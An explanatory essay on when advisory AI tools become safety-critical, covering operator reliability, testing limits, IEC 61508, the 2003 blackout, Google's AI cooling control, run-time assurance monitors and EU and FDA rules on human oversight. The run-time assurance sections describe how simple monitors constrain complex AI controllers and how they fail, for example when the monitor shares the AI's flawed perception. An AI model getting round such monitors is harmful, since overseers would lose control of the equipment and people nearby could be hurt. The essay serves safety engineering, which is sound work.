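People are also harder to test than equipment. A valve can seize without anyone noticing, and HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of such a hidden fault grows until the next test. The average PFD is roughly the yearly rate of hidden dangerous faults multiplied by half the interval between tests. A valve that develops such a fault once in 50 years has a PFD of 0.01 if technicians test it every year and 0.05 if they test it every five. For an operator, Chambers replaces this formula with the probability of human error and puts a question mark beside it. He also asks how anyone could establish that operators stay as reliable as the original estimate assumed.

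Even the tenfold credit is probably too generous for most AI tools, because it is meant for a particular kind of alarm. EEMUA's guidance on safety-related alarms, as summarised by HSE, calls for a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant" and that the operator has been trained to carry out. The alarm must look different from all others, have the highest priority and stay visible while it is active. A tool that displays a 63% chance of overpressure and leaves the response to the operator's judgment meets none of these conditions. Experiments are needed to find out how often people act correctly on such advice, because the alarm convention doesn't cover it.

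### Why the tool and the operator are not two checks

Many organisations count the person as a second check on the tool. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, expect that an assistance system will normally need no safety integrity level (SIL) if a human can always override it. That is reasonable when the danger is a wrong suggestion that the user can recognise as wrong. But the ability to override doesn't help when the tool misses something, because there is no suggestion to override.

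Suppose that the tool misses 1% of pressure rises and that an operator watching the gauges by herself would miss 20%. For simplicity, suppose also that anyone who knows about a rise always opens the valve. If the tool and the operator detect rises independently, both will miss 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2% of them, or 1 in 500, which exactly meets the vessel's requirement.

This multiplication is correct only if the operator is as likely to spot a rise that the tool missed as any other rise. If she relies on the tool and seldom looks at the gauges unless it alerts her, she might catch only a tenth of its misses. Then 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9% of rises go undetected, and an accident happens about every 1,100 years instead of every 5,000, as estimated in the safety case. Testing how well she reads the gauges without the tool would not reveal the problem, because she would still score 80%.

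The tool is still worth having. Without it, she would miss a fifth of all rises, and the vessel would burst about every 50 years. But the manager is wrong to count her unaided performance as a second layer of protection, because she no longer works unaided.

Two detectors can fail together even if neither relies on the other, because some dangers are hard for both to detect. Suppose 5% of rises are unusually slow. The tool misses a fifth of these and none of the rest, so its overall miss rate is 1%. The operator, who ignores the tool, misses 80% of the slow rises and about 17% of the others, so her overall miss rate is about 20%. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.8% of all rises, four times the 0.2% that multiplying their overall miss rates would give. A shared pressure sensor has a similar effect.

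Process engineers already have rules against this kind of double counting. According to LANL, components that have to work together to protect someone count as one layer of protection, however many there are. Chambers reports that HSE gives an operator no credit as a separate layer if she relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display, works the same valve as another layer, or has other tasks competing for her time. All three conditions are common where an AI tool shares a control room with other systems. In their 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, also warned that operators who rely too much on AI can miss critical information if the AI misses it.

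The same difficulty arises in hospitals. If a radiologist looks mainly at the regions that a cancer-detection tool has marked, the hospital has something closer to one reader of each scan than the two it may claim. Even if she reads the scan first, she and the tool may miss the same faint tumours.

### How much testing can show

To show that the tool is so reliable that these concerns hardly matter, the supplier would need a number of tests that grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. If a tool fails on a share *p* of demands, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which requires about 3/*p* tests, all passed.

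To show that the pressure tool misses fewer than 1% of rises, the supplier needs about 300 tests without a miss. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 500, the supplier needs about 1,500 tests without a miss, or nearly 2,400 with one miss. Real rises come once in 10 years, so a single plant would need 15,000 years to have 1,500 of them. The supplier therefore has to use simulated or historical cases, and the result holds only if they resemble the rises that the plant will experience. The most worrying cases are the ones nobody thought to simulate. Strictly, the supplier also has to restart the count whenever it retrains the model.

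Two papers from 1993 applied this reasoning to the most demanding uses of software, such as flight control, where the target may be one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that would take about three billion hours without failure, or more than 300,000 years of running a single copy. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can measure reliability at that level by testing. Combining several versions of a program, which they also considered, doesn't avoid the problem, because calculating the combined reliability assumes that the versions fail independently, and testing that assumption would take just as long.

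Littlewood and Strigini put the limit more intuitively. If a program has run for some period without failing, and we have no other evidence about it, its chance of running equally long again without failing is only about one half. Five years without a failure are therefore weak evidence that the program will run for the next fifty without one. Both papers allow for other kinds of evidence, such as an analysis of a simple design, but that kind is the hardest to get for a neural network.

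The requirement for the vessel is much less strict than the one for an aircraft, and 1,500 good simulated tests might be feasible. But a supplier who sells a tool as advisory has little reason to run them, and few buyers ask for them.

When there is no such evidence, US military practice is to assume that the software always fails. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, quotes a Defense Department handbook that tells analysts to set the failure probability of unsupported software to 1. They then see how likely the accident becomes. Under this assumption, the vessel bursts at most once in 5,000 years with the separate shutdown in place, but once every 10 years with only the tool and the operator.

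Smith's own model of a warning display shows how easy it is to treat the display and the operator as independent when they are not. He assumes that an accident happens only if the display fails to warn and the operator fails to respond, and he puts the operator's failure rate at 1 in 1,000, so his accident probability is 1 in 1,000 even with a display that always fails. But if the display was the operator's only prompt, she has nothing to respond to, and the probability should be close to 1. His failure rate for the operator is also a tenth of the lowest rate that HSE would accept. He offers these numbers as nominal values for sorting software into control categories, and they should not be used in a safety case.

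### What IEC 61508 says about AI

Some engineers would consider the question already settled because IEC 61508 forbids AI in safety functions. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, hold that the standard practically rules AI out at SIL 2 and above. They cite a table in Part 3, the software part, which marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for those levels. On their reading, this is because AI makes software harder to understand, predict and test.

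Braband and Schäbe read the same table more narrowly. The full entry is "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", and the next one, also not recommended from SIL 2 upwards, is "Dynamic reconfiguration". They take both to mean a control system that responds to its own faults by changing its behaviour, which would make it unpredictable. On their reading, the table does not cover a neural network that estimates pressure as part of the system's ordinary work.

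The narrower reading fits the wording of the table better, although the explanation in Part 7 counts against it by also mentioning forecasting faults, maintenance and "supervisory actions". But that explanation assumes that an AI's rules can come directly from the specification and that engineers can check them against it, which fits older rule-based expert systems but not a network trained on data. Even on the broader reading, the standard does not ban AI. A developer who uses a technique that is not recommended must justify the choice and agree it with the assessor. At SIL 1, the table does not recommend against AI.

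The table therefore doesn't show whether the pressure tool could be part of a SIL 2 function, and nobody should cite the table as permission. IEC 61508 is written for software that behaves predictably, so that any errors are design mistakes, which careful development can reduce to an acceptable level. Braband and Schäbe argue that a trained model also has a statistical error rate, for which the assessor must set aside part of the failure budget. The pressure tool would fail at this step because its 1% error rate exceeds the whole budget.

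A third edition of IEC 61508 has been in preparation, so a contract or safety case that relies on the entry should name the edition. Until a new edition replaces it, the 2010 text remains in force, and it predates the rise of deep learning. TR 5469 is a better guide for present-day AI.

A tool labelled advisory can still fall under IEC 61508. Sovrano and Masetti's list of systems to which the standard can apply includes information-based decision support tools whose wrong results may affect safety.

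### The blackout of August 2003

Software can contribute to a disaster even if it is not AI and only informs people. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and in Ontario lost power. In its 2004 final report, the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

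FirstEnergy's control room had software that sounded an alarm when a line failed or a reading went out of range. Shortly after 2.14 pm, the software stopped working and gave no sign that it had. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Between 3.05 and 3.41 pm, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees, and protective relays disconnected each one as designed. The power shifted to the remaining lines, which began to overload.

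Information about the failures was available throughout. Measurements from the grid still reached the control room, but the operators usually relied on alarms to know where to look. Neighbouring utilities telephoned to report trouble. When one of them asked about a line that had briefly disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator, who had not received the alarm he should have, replied that he had no indication of it. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working again.

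Just after 4.05 pm another major line disconnected, and the failures spread across the region within minutes. The Task Force estimated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the line disconnected could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had almost two hours to act after the alarms failed, and they had at least one separate source of information, but they didn't know they needed it.

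The alarm failure was one of several causes the Task Force identified, along with the trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of the weaknesses in its grid, and a regional coordinator whose analysis tools were not working properly that afternoon. But with working alarms, the operators would have known that the first line had failed an hour before the collapse.

Testing had not revealed the fault. Kevin Poulsen reported in SecurityFocus in 2004 that two processes had tried to change the same data at once, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. A manager at GE Energy, the supplier, told him that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. Braband and Schäbe say that three million failure-free hours are needed to support a claim of SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. Software with a record that long can still fail occasionally, and a control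 room has to be able to cope when it does.

### The case for letting machines act

By these calculations, keeping a person in the loop can make a system less safe. In the pressure example, requiring the operator to act makes accidents about eleven times as frequent, because the operator fails about ten times as often as the tool. If the owners connected the tool directly to the relief valve, the protection would fail on 1% of demands instead of 10.9%, and the average time between accidents would increase from 92 years to 1,000.

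Crash records from cars provide evidence of this effect. In a 2017 study, Cicchino, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that cars with a forward collision warning, which leaves the braking to the driver, ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often than similar cars without one. For cars that also braked automatically, the reduction was 50%. The two groups of owners may have differed in other ways, but the gap is plausible because automatic braking doesn't depend on how quickly a distracted driver reacts.

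Aviation uses both advisory and automatic safety systems. TCAS, the standard collision avoidance system on airliners, usually instructs the crew to climb or descend, and they have a few seconds to comply. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS instructed one crew to climb, but an air traffic controller who had noticed the conflict late told them to descend. They followed the controller while the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS had instructed, and the collision killed 71 people. Some newer airliners can fly the manoeuvre automatically. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, which has saved pilots who had lost consciousness and could not have responded to a warning.

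These systems show that software can belong on the safety-critical path, and that a person there can do harm. But their developers designed them for that role. An automatic braking system has a defined job. The US road safety regulator's 2024 rule specifies the speeds at which a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, and it includes tests in which the car must not brake hard for something harmless, such as a steel plate in the road. The system's authority is also narrow, since it can brake when a crash is imminent but cannot steer. TCAS gives only vertical instructions, and it works separately from the controllers whose mistakes it is meant to catch. The F-16 system intervenes only at the last moment when it can still save the aircraft, so that it doesn't interfere with a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

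An advisory tool that people have gradually come to rely on for safety has been through none of this. To connect the pressure tool to the valve responsibly, the plant would have to specify which pressure rises the tool must detect and how quickly. A 1% miss rate would still be too high, so either the supplier would have to improve the tool and support the new miss rate with about 1,500 realistic tests, or the plant would need a second, independent layer of protection. Someone would also have to find out how often the tool would open the valve unnecessarily. One false alert a month would mean 120 needless releases for every real emergency, and an operator might have stopped all of those releases. A simple pressure switch that opens the valve at a fixed limit could do the same job and would need much less evidence to justify it. HSE advises favouring simple technical solutions over complex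 ones.

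## How to keep an advisory tool off the safety-critical path

Most organisations that buy an advisory tool don't intend to connect it to physical equipment. They want people to use it every day without anyone's safety coming to depend on it, which takes some engineering at the start and regular checks afterwards. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries gave advice on this in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025). Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

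### Six steps, in order

A plant first needs a protective function that takes no input from the tool. For the pressure vessel, this is the automatic shutdown. Giving the shutdown its own sensors costs more than sharing them with the tool, but it prevents one stuck sensor from giving both systems a false reading. If they share sensors, the sensors should belong to the shutdown, and the tool should receive only a copy of the readings. Taking no input also means the tool can't silence an alarm. A program that suppresses alarms it classifies as false can't move any equipment, but people may die if it suppresses a real one. The separation has failed if engineers have to adjust the shutdown whenever the supplier updates the tool, or if the shutdown behaves differently in a test with the tool's server unplugged.

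The next step is to send data out of the plant without letting the tool change anything there. CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage plants to push data out to the AI system instead of giving it standing access to the plant's network. Their main concern is that an intruder could use the AI as a way in, but the arrangement also stops the tool's own errors from reaching the equipment. A plant can enforce it with software permissions or with a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction. The diode is less convenient, but nobody can override it in a hurry. Operators can most simply read the forecasts on a separate screen with no connection to the control system. Offices can do something similar with database permissions. A fraud-scoring tool should be able to read claims but not set the flag that stops a payment. One sign that the separation has failed is a script, written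 to save retyping, that copies the tool's recommendations into the control system.

Operators also need to keep seeing the original instruments. Displaying them permanently beside the forecast is better than putting them on a page that operators have to open, because an operator may then notice that the gauge and the forecast disagree without looking for a problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. On a hospital ward, the equivalent is a nurse who still takes the patient's pulse. This step has failed if operators quote the forecast instead of the gauge at shift handover, or if a gauge stays broken for weeks and nobody complains.

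The fourth step is to decide what people do when the tool stops working. They first have to notice that it has stopped, which FirstEnergy's operators did not in 2003. A display can show the time of its last update and go blank when the data are too old. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that an AI component report "unknown" when its inputs are missing or its uncertainty is too high, instead of passing on a doubtful result. The organisation can then tell staff to carry on, to work within tighter limits or to stop. If the tool is truly advisory, carrying on should be safe, but operators who have used its forecasts to run closer to the limit must first move back. To test this, a manager can disconnect the tool, time how long it takes anyone to notice, and check whether the shift supervisor has a defined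 response to follow or has to phone someone to find out what to do.

The plant needs a way back to manual or conventional operation, because operators may have to stop using a tool that is still producing output. CISA and ASD's ACSC call for such a fallback in every AI-enabled process, and for performance thresholds below which the plant reverts to systems without AI. A conventional controller is the better fallback where the process changes faster than a person can follow, though manual operation may be enough for a slow process. Neither will work if it needs settings that only the tool calculates, or more people than the shift now has. Someone on each shift needs the authority to make the switch without asking permission. The agencies also advise buyers to agree with the supplier on the conditions under which operators can disable AI features.

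The last step is to run regular exercises with the tool switched off. They preserve skills that people would otherwise lose, and they expose dependencies that nobody wrote down. A full night shift that includes starting up a unit will reveal more than a quiet hour, and a simulator can add dangers that no one would create in a live plant. The useful measurement is the time from the first abnormal reading to the correct action. If the crew takes six minutes with the tool and eleven without it, and the vessel can burst after eight, then the crew depends on the tool. The same is true if managers keep postponing the exercise because running without the tool seems too risky.

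### What the agencies say about AI that acts

CISA and ASD's ACSC say that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions in industrial plants on its own, and that it can fabricate plausible data. They conclude that AI such as large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The agencies don't make clear how much "such as" covers. Their list of AI applications includes small predictive models that run on a plant's local controllers and help to balance loads or maintain a known safe state. Keeping a process in a safe state is a safety function, so the sentence is hard to read as a ban on all AI in safety. It applies most clearly to LLMs, which the agencies expect to be used mostly in business systems, on data exported from the plant.

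They also accept that AI may act on controls, within limits. They advise plants to restrict active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest three kinds of human intervention point, based on safety thresholds, the output of alternative sensors, and changes of state. In a furnace, for example, the AI might adjust the temperature by up to five degrees on its own but need an operator's approval for larger changes. It might also have to pause for the operator's decision when a separate thermometer disagrees with its estimate, and get the operator's consent to start up or shut down.

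When an AI only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest feeding them into the plant's existing process for approving changes. That process works for a proposal to replace a bearing next month but is far too slow for a gas leak.

An intervention point works only if the person at it responds correctly, and the agencies give no figure for how reliable that person must be. The usual assumption that an operator fails one time in ten still applies. Small approved steps can also add up to a large change without any one step crossing a threshold. The guidance is voluntary, and a company that cites it still has to show that its own protection works.

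### A hydrogen tool beside a conventional shutdown

The hydrogen tool of Flehmig and colleagues is an example of this separation. The sensors belong to the emergency shutdown, and the AI receives copies of their readings and sends nothing back. Because the two share sensors, the shutdown needs enough sensors to keep working when one gives a wrong reading.

The forecast has two stages. When any sensor measures more than 0.9% hydrogen, seven small neural networks spend ten seconds estimating the size of the leak from 29 sensors, and the tool averages their estimates. A second model, a Gaussian process, then predicts the concentration at any point in the room over the next few time steps. It gives a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate, and the range usually widens where the model has little data.

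Operators would see a map of the predicted concentrations and another of the uncertainty in those predictions. The display would also sort the forecast into three zones around the 4% flammability limit. Well below the limit, it would show the trend. As the forecast approached the limit, it would recommend measures such as slower fuelling, ventilation or water sprinklers, and the operator would decide whether to take them. If sensor readings reached the limit, the shutdown would trigger automatically. Flehmig and colleagues want operators to treat an uncertain forecast as a reason to act, because an unnecessary burst of ventilation is much cheaper than a shutdown.

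The team had data from 22 physical experiments and 10 simulations, six of which reproduced experiments, and held back four tests for the final evaluation. The concentration forecasts were off by about 1.8 percentage points on average when given the true leak rate, and by 2.5 points when given the tool's own estimate, as in real use. An error of 2.5 points is large relative to a limit of 4%. The test readings averaged 10%, so we can infer little from this error about accuracy near the limit, where the display has to distinguish between zones.

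The ranges meant to contain 95% of the readings contained 99%, which is an error on the side of caution. But they were 12.8 percentage points wide on average, and an operator can't tell from a range that wide around a forecast of 4% whether the gas will burn. The ranges may be narrower at low concentrations.

The most worrying result is that the tool severely underestimated the size of leaks above 1 gram per second, which few of the experiments included. Its forecasts would therefore be too low when the danger was greatest. Flehmig and colleagues give this as a reason the tool must remain advisory.

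The tool's forecast could also become wrong during a leak. The tool fixes its estimate of the leak after ten seconds and keeps it until the leak ends, so if the leak grows, the forecast stays too low. The model also has no input for active ventilation, so once an operator follows its recommendation to turn on the fans, the forecast does not account for them. An operator who has been told about these limits would go back to the sensors, which is another reason to keep the sensor readings in view.

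Flehmig and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They tested it in a simple channel, without the obstructions and fans of a ship's tank room. They have designed AI safeguards to check incoming data and flag unfamiliar situations, but these still have to be built. The team measured errors in concentration, which doesn't show how many seconds of warning operators would gain or whether they would use them well. A port that wanted to adopt the design would need a trial with its own operators to find out.

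### How a tool drifts onto the path

Like the port that came to rely on its hydrogen tool, other organisations can put a tool on the safety-critical path through small decisions that seem sensible at the time:

- *Staff cuts.* A control room has two operators, and one of them spends much of the shift watching the gauges. The tool does this well, so the company doesn't replace her when she retires.
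- *Removed alarms.* An engineer who is reducing the number of alarms deletes one because the tool gives the same warning earlier. The tool had been a supplement to the alarm and is now a substitute for it.
- *One-click acceptance.* Doctors used to enter each dose themselves after reading the tool's suggestion. The new version fills in the dose and adds an "accept" button, so a wrong dose now goes through unless someone stops to change it.
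- *Shorter response times.* Benefits officers had ten minutes for each claim, and reading the file takes six. Because the tool has made them faster, their manager sets a target of three minutes, and they can no longer read the file.

The people who make these decisions often work in different departments and may never discuss them with each other. Personnel handles the retirement, engineering deletes the alarm, and the software supplier adds the button. Each can truthfully say that the tool worked both before and after their change. The tool's good record makes the next change easier to justify, although that record dates from when other protection was still in place.

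CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend an inventory of AI components and the other components that rely on them. To catch a gradual drift into reliance on the tool, the inventory also has to include people and procedures, such as a night round that the ward dropped because the sepsis software was running. The organisation then needs a rule that requires someone to check the inventory before a change, which could read as follows.

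Nobody may make any of these changes until a named person has classified the tool again for every danger that the change affects:

1. Removing, disabling or relaxing an alarm, instrument, automatic protection or manual check for a danger that the tool also covers, even for an afternoon.
2. Reducing the staff, the training or the time available to check the tool's output.
3. Changing how people accept or reject a recommendation, including what happens if they do nothing.
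4. Giving the tool write access, or feeding its output into another program.
5. Making its output the trigger for an action in a written procedure.
6. Running the process closer to a limit because of its forecasts.
7. Retraining or replacing the model, or using it in a new place.

That person reclassifies the tool by going back to the three questions about failure. If the change would make the tool a control element, the organisation can drop the change, add other protection, or accept the tool as part of a safety function, with all the evidence that this requires. The person who decides should not report to the manager whose budget the change would help. Temporary changes need an end date, after which the old arrangement returns automatically.

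An advisory tool can drift onto the safety-critical path without anyone proposing a change, because operators stop looking at the gauges. A yearly review of the logs can detect this. Suppose the share of corrective actions that operators took before the tool alerted them fell from 40% to 5% over two years. The tool may have become quicker, or the operators may be waiting for it. An exercise with the tool switched off will show which explanation is right.

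### Google's move from advice to control

Some organisations deliberately move a tool from advice to control. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reported that machine learning from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had helped cut the cost of cooling Google's data centres. At that stage, the software only recommended settings, and the data centre managers decided whether to use them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

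Two years later, the software controlled the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators had asked for this. They had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but found that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In a less careful organisation, the same complaint could easily have led to a button that accepts every recommendation at once.

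Google redesigned the system instead. Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and discards those in which it has low confidence. It checks the rest against safety limits set by the operators and sends its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid jolting the equipment. Operators can also turn off AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to the site's conventional rules.

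The designers also gave up some savings for safety by limiting the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used. Its improvement over past performance rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, and Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured. Other organisations could likewise give an AI little freedom at first and more as evidence accumulates.

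The case has limits as a model for safety. The account comes from the company that built the system, and it doesn't include how often the safeguards were triggered. A failure would also mainly threaten servers rather than lives. It is also unclear how the system works today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described it in January as making recommendations that operators review and carry out, with more automation planned. Google may have returned to using the system only for advice, the system may work differently at different sites, or the magazine may have described the older arrangement.

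### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Google's local check resembles a more general method called *run-time assurance*. A complex controller runs the process, and a simpler monitor checks what it does. If the next command could lead to danger, the monitor switches to a backup controller or alters the command just enough to make it safe. The version that switches to a backup is called the Simplex architecture.

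*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, in which the pilot is the complex controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor ordered him three times over the radio to recover, but he could not respond. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

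The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed, which may be well before anything looks wrong. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 400 / 16 = 25 metres. At 24 metres, it can no longer avoid the wall, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set of safe states, from which the backup can keep the system out of danger indefinitely. The monitor has to keep the car in the smaller set.

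This calculation needs the car's speed, its distance from the wall and its brakes, but not how the main controller chooses its commands, so that controller could be a neural network that nobody fully understands. Engineers can concentrate their proofs on the simpler monitor and backup, and they don't have to repeat them when someone retrains the network. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the same idea in the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that older and simpler design.

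The guarantee depends on how accurately the monitor models the physical system. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared and need 50 metres to stop. A monitor that assumes dry asphalt would still not brake until the car was 25 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at about 50 km/h. Designers can assume the worst braking they expect, but the monitor will then intervene unnecessarily more often.

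Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. In a *latched* system, the backup stays in control until the process meets a set condition, while an *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the state is safe again. For a chemical plant, a latched system that waits for an engineer's approval is usually more sensible, because it leaves time to find out why the controller went wrong.

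The method also needs a safe state that the backup can reach. A car can stop and a reactor can vent, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup might circle in clear air. Decisions about people seldom have a state that is safe for everyone. Continuing a benefit payment until an officer has read the file comes close, but a patient who may need surgery tonight has no such default.

Zheng and colleagues propose run-time assurance for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as LLMs. In their design, the models help to interpret scenes and plan but don't control the machine directly, and a verified safe controller can take over at run time. This is a research agenda, not a tested product, and they acknowledge that perception errors can carry over into the description of the world that the safety checks rely on. If the model that recognises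 pedestrians misses one, a monitor that gets its picture of the road from the same model won't trigger the brakes. The monitor therefore needs independent sensing, as the vessel's shutdown does.

Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller. Each time an AI controller pushes the pressure vessel to its limit, safety depends on the monitor and the backup, which can also fail.

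## What the law counts as human oversight

A tool that plays no part in any safety function can still cause someone to lose a loan, a job or a benefit payment. An organisation that wants to use one therefore also has to find out whether strict legal rules apply, whether the law counts what its staff do as human involvement, and what their oversight has to achieve.

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It puts most duties on the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the *deployer*, which uses it. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes article by article.

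### Does a tool escape the rules because it only advises?

Apart from a few bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or what people use it for.

The product rule depends on the term *safety component*, which Article 3(14) defines as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. According to the recitals, the provider determines that purpose. On its own, this would let a provider avoid the label by describing its tool as an efficiency aid. A new paragraph in Article 6 also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation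 or convenience, but the next paragraph covers again any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

Legal classification therefore depends on the consequences of failure as well as the label, much like the three questions about failure. The same approach appears in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports their example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software is a safety component whatever the provider calls it, because a failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The Commission wrote this before the Omnibus was final, but the new paragraph on failure supports the same result.

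A safety component is high-risk under the product rule only if certain EU product laws cover the product and require an outside body to assess it. The Act separately lists as high-risk the safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Operators at the second chemical plant rely on the forecasting program's warnings to open the coolant valve, so lives depend on it. But the program might fit neither description, and then it would not legally be high-risk.

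Most tools that support decisions about people come under the other rule. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as benefits. Keeping a person in the decision does not take a system off this list. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so it can't also be a reason to exempt them.

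Suppliers of advisory tools are more likely to rely on Article 6(3). It exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers a system intended to do one of four things:

1. Perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
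2. Improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter.
3. Detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A school might use such a tool to find a teacher whose marks are unusually harsh.
4. Prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the documents in a file.

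None of these describes a program that recommends whom to hire or whose benefits to stop. Even a tool that fits the list loses the exemption if it *profiles* people, as most tools that score individuals do. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about people, such as their reliability or financial situation.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system, and must also register the system. A deployer can therefore ask to see the assessment before buying. Terms of service that exclude high-risk uses are weak evidence that a system isn't intended for them, because the European Commission would disregard those terms if the rest of the sales material promotes such uses. A supplier also could not avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts that look harmless, since under the draft, linked systems are assessed together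 if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

A deployer can also become a provider without writing any software. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on the law blog Data Protection Report, gives the example of a company that sets up a general-purpose AI tool to sift job applications. Because the company gives the tool a high-risk purpose, it takes on the provider's much heavier duties.

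The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They are also still a draft and may change. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### The American test for clinical advice

In US medicine, a tool can escape regulation partly because a clinician is able to check it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then does not review it before sale. The current interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. To stay outside device regulation, the software must:

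1. not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings;
2. display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or general material such as clinical guidelines;
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment;
4. enable the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

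The first criterion excludes many of the best-known AI tools. The program that looks for bleeding in head scans analyses images, so it is a device even if a radiologist reads every scan carefully.

The fourth is the FDA's version of asking whether someone has the time and information to notice an error. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the patients in the development data resemble their own. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values in the patient's data. The FDA wants the most important information first, because long documentation would not help a doctor who has ten minutes per patient.

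Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion however well the developer documents it, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Its guidance includes a program that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, which is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. By the same reasoning, the sepsis warning on a hospital ward is probably a device too.

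The FDA had dealt with urgency mainly under the third criterion. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 guidance removed most of that language and made time pressure a factor under the fourth. Urgent software is still regulated, but now mainly because users may lack the time to check it. The guidance also relaxes the rule against software that offers a single answer. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

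The fourth criterion is weaker than it may appear, because it concerns what the developer intends to make possible. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test with users whether their design works. A doctor who can follow the software's reasoning may also still lack a separate source of information to check it against. Suppose a patient's record gives her weight as 80 kilograms instead of 60. A dosing program could show every step of its calculation, and a doctor could approve each one, but the dose would still be a third too high. The doctor would have to look at the patient or weigh her to find the mistake.

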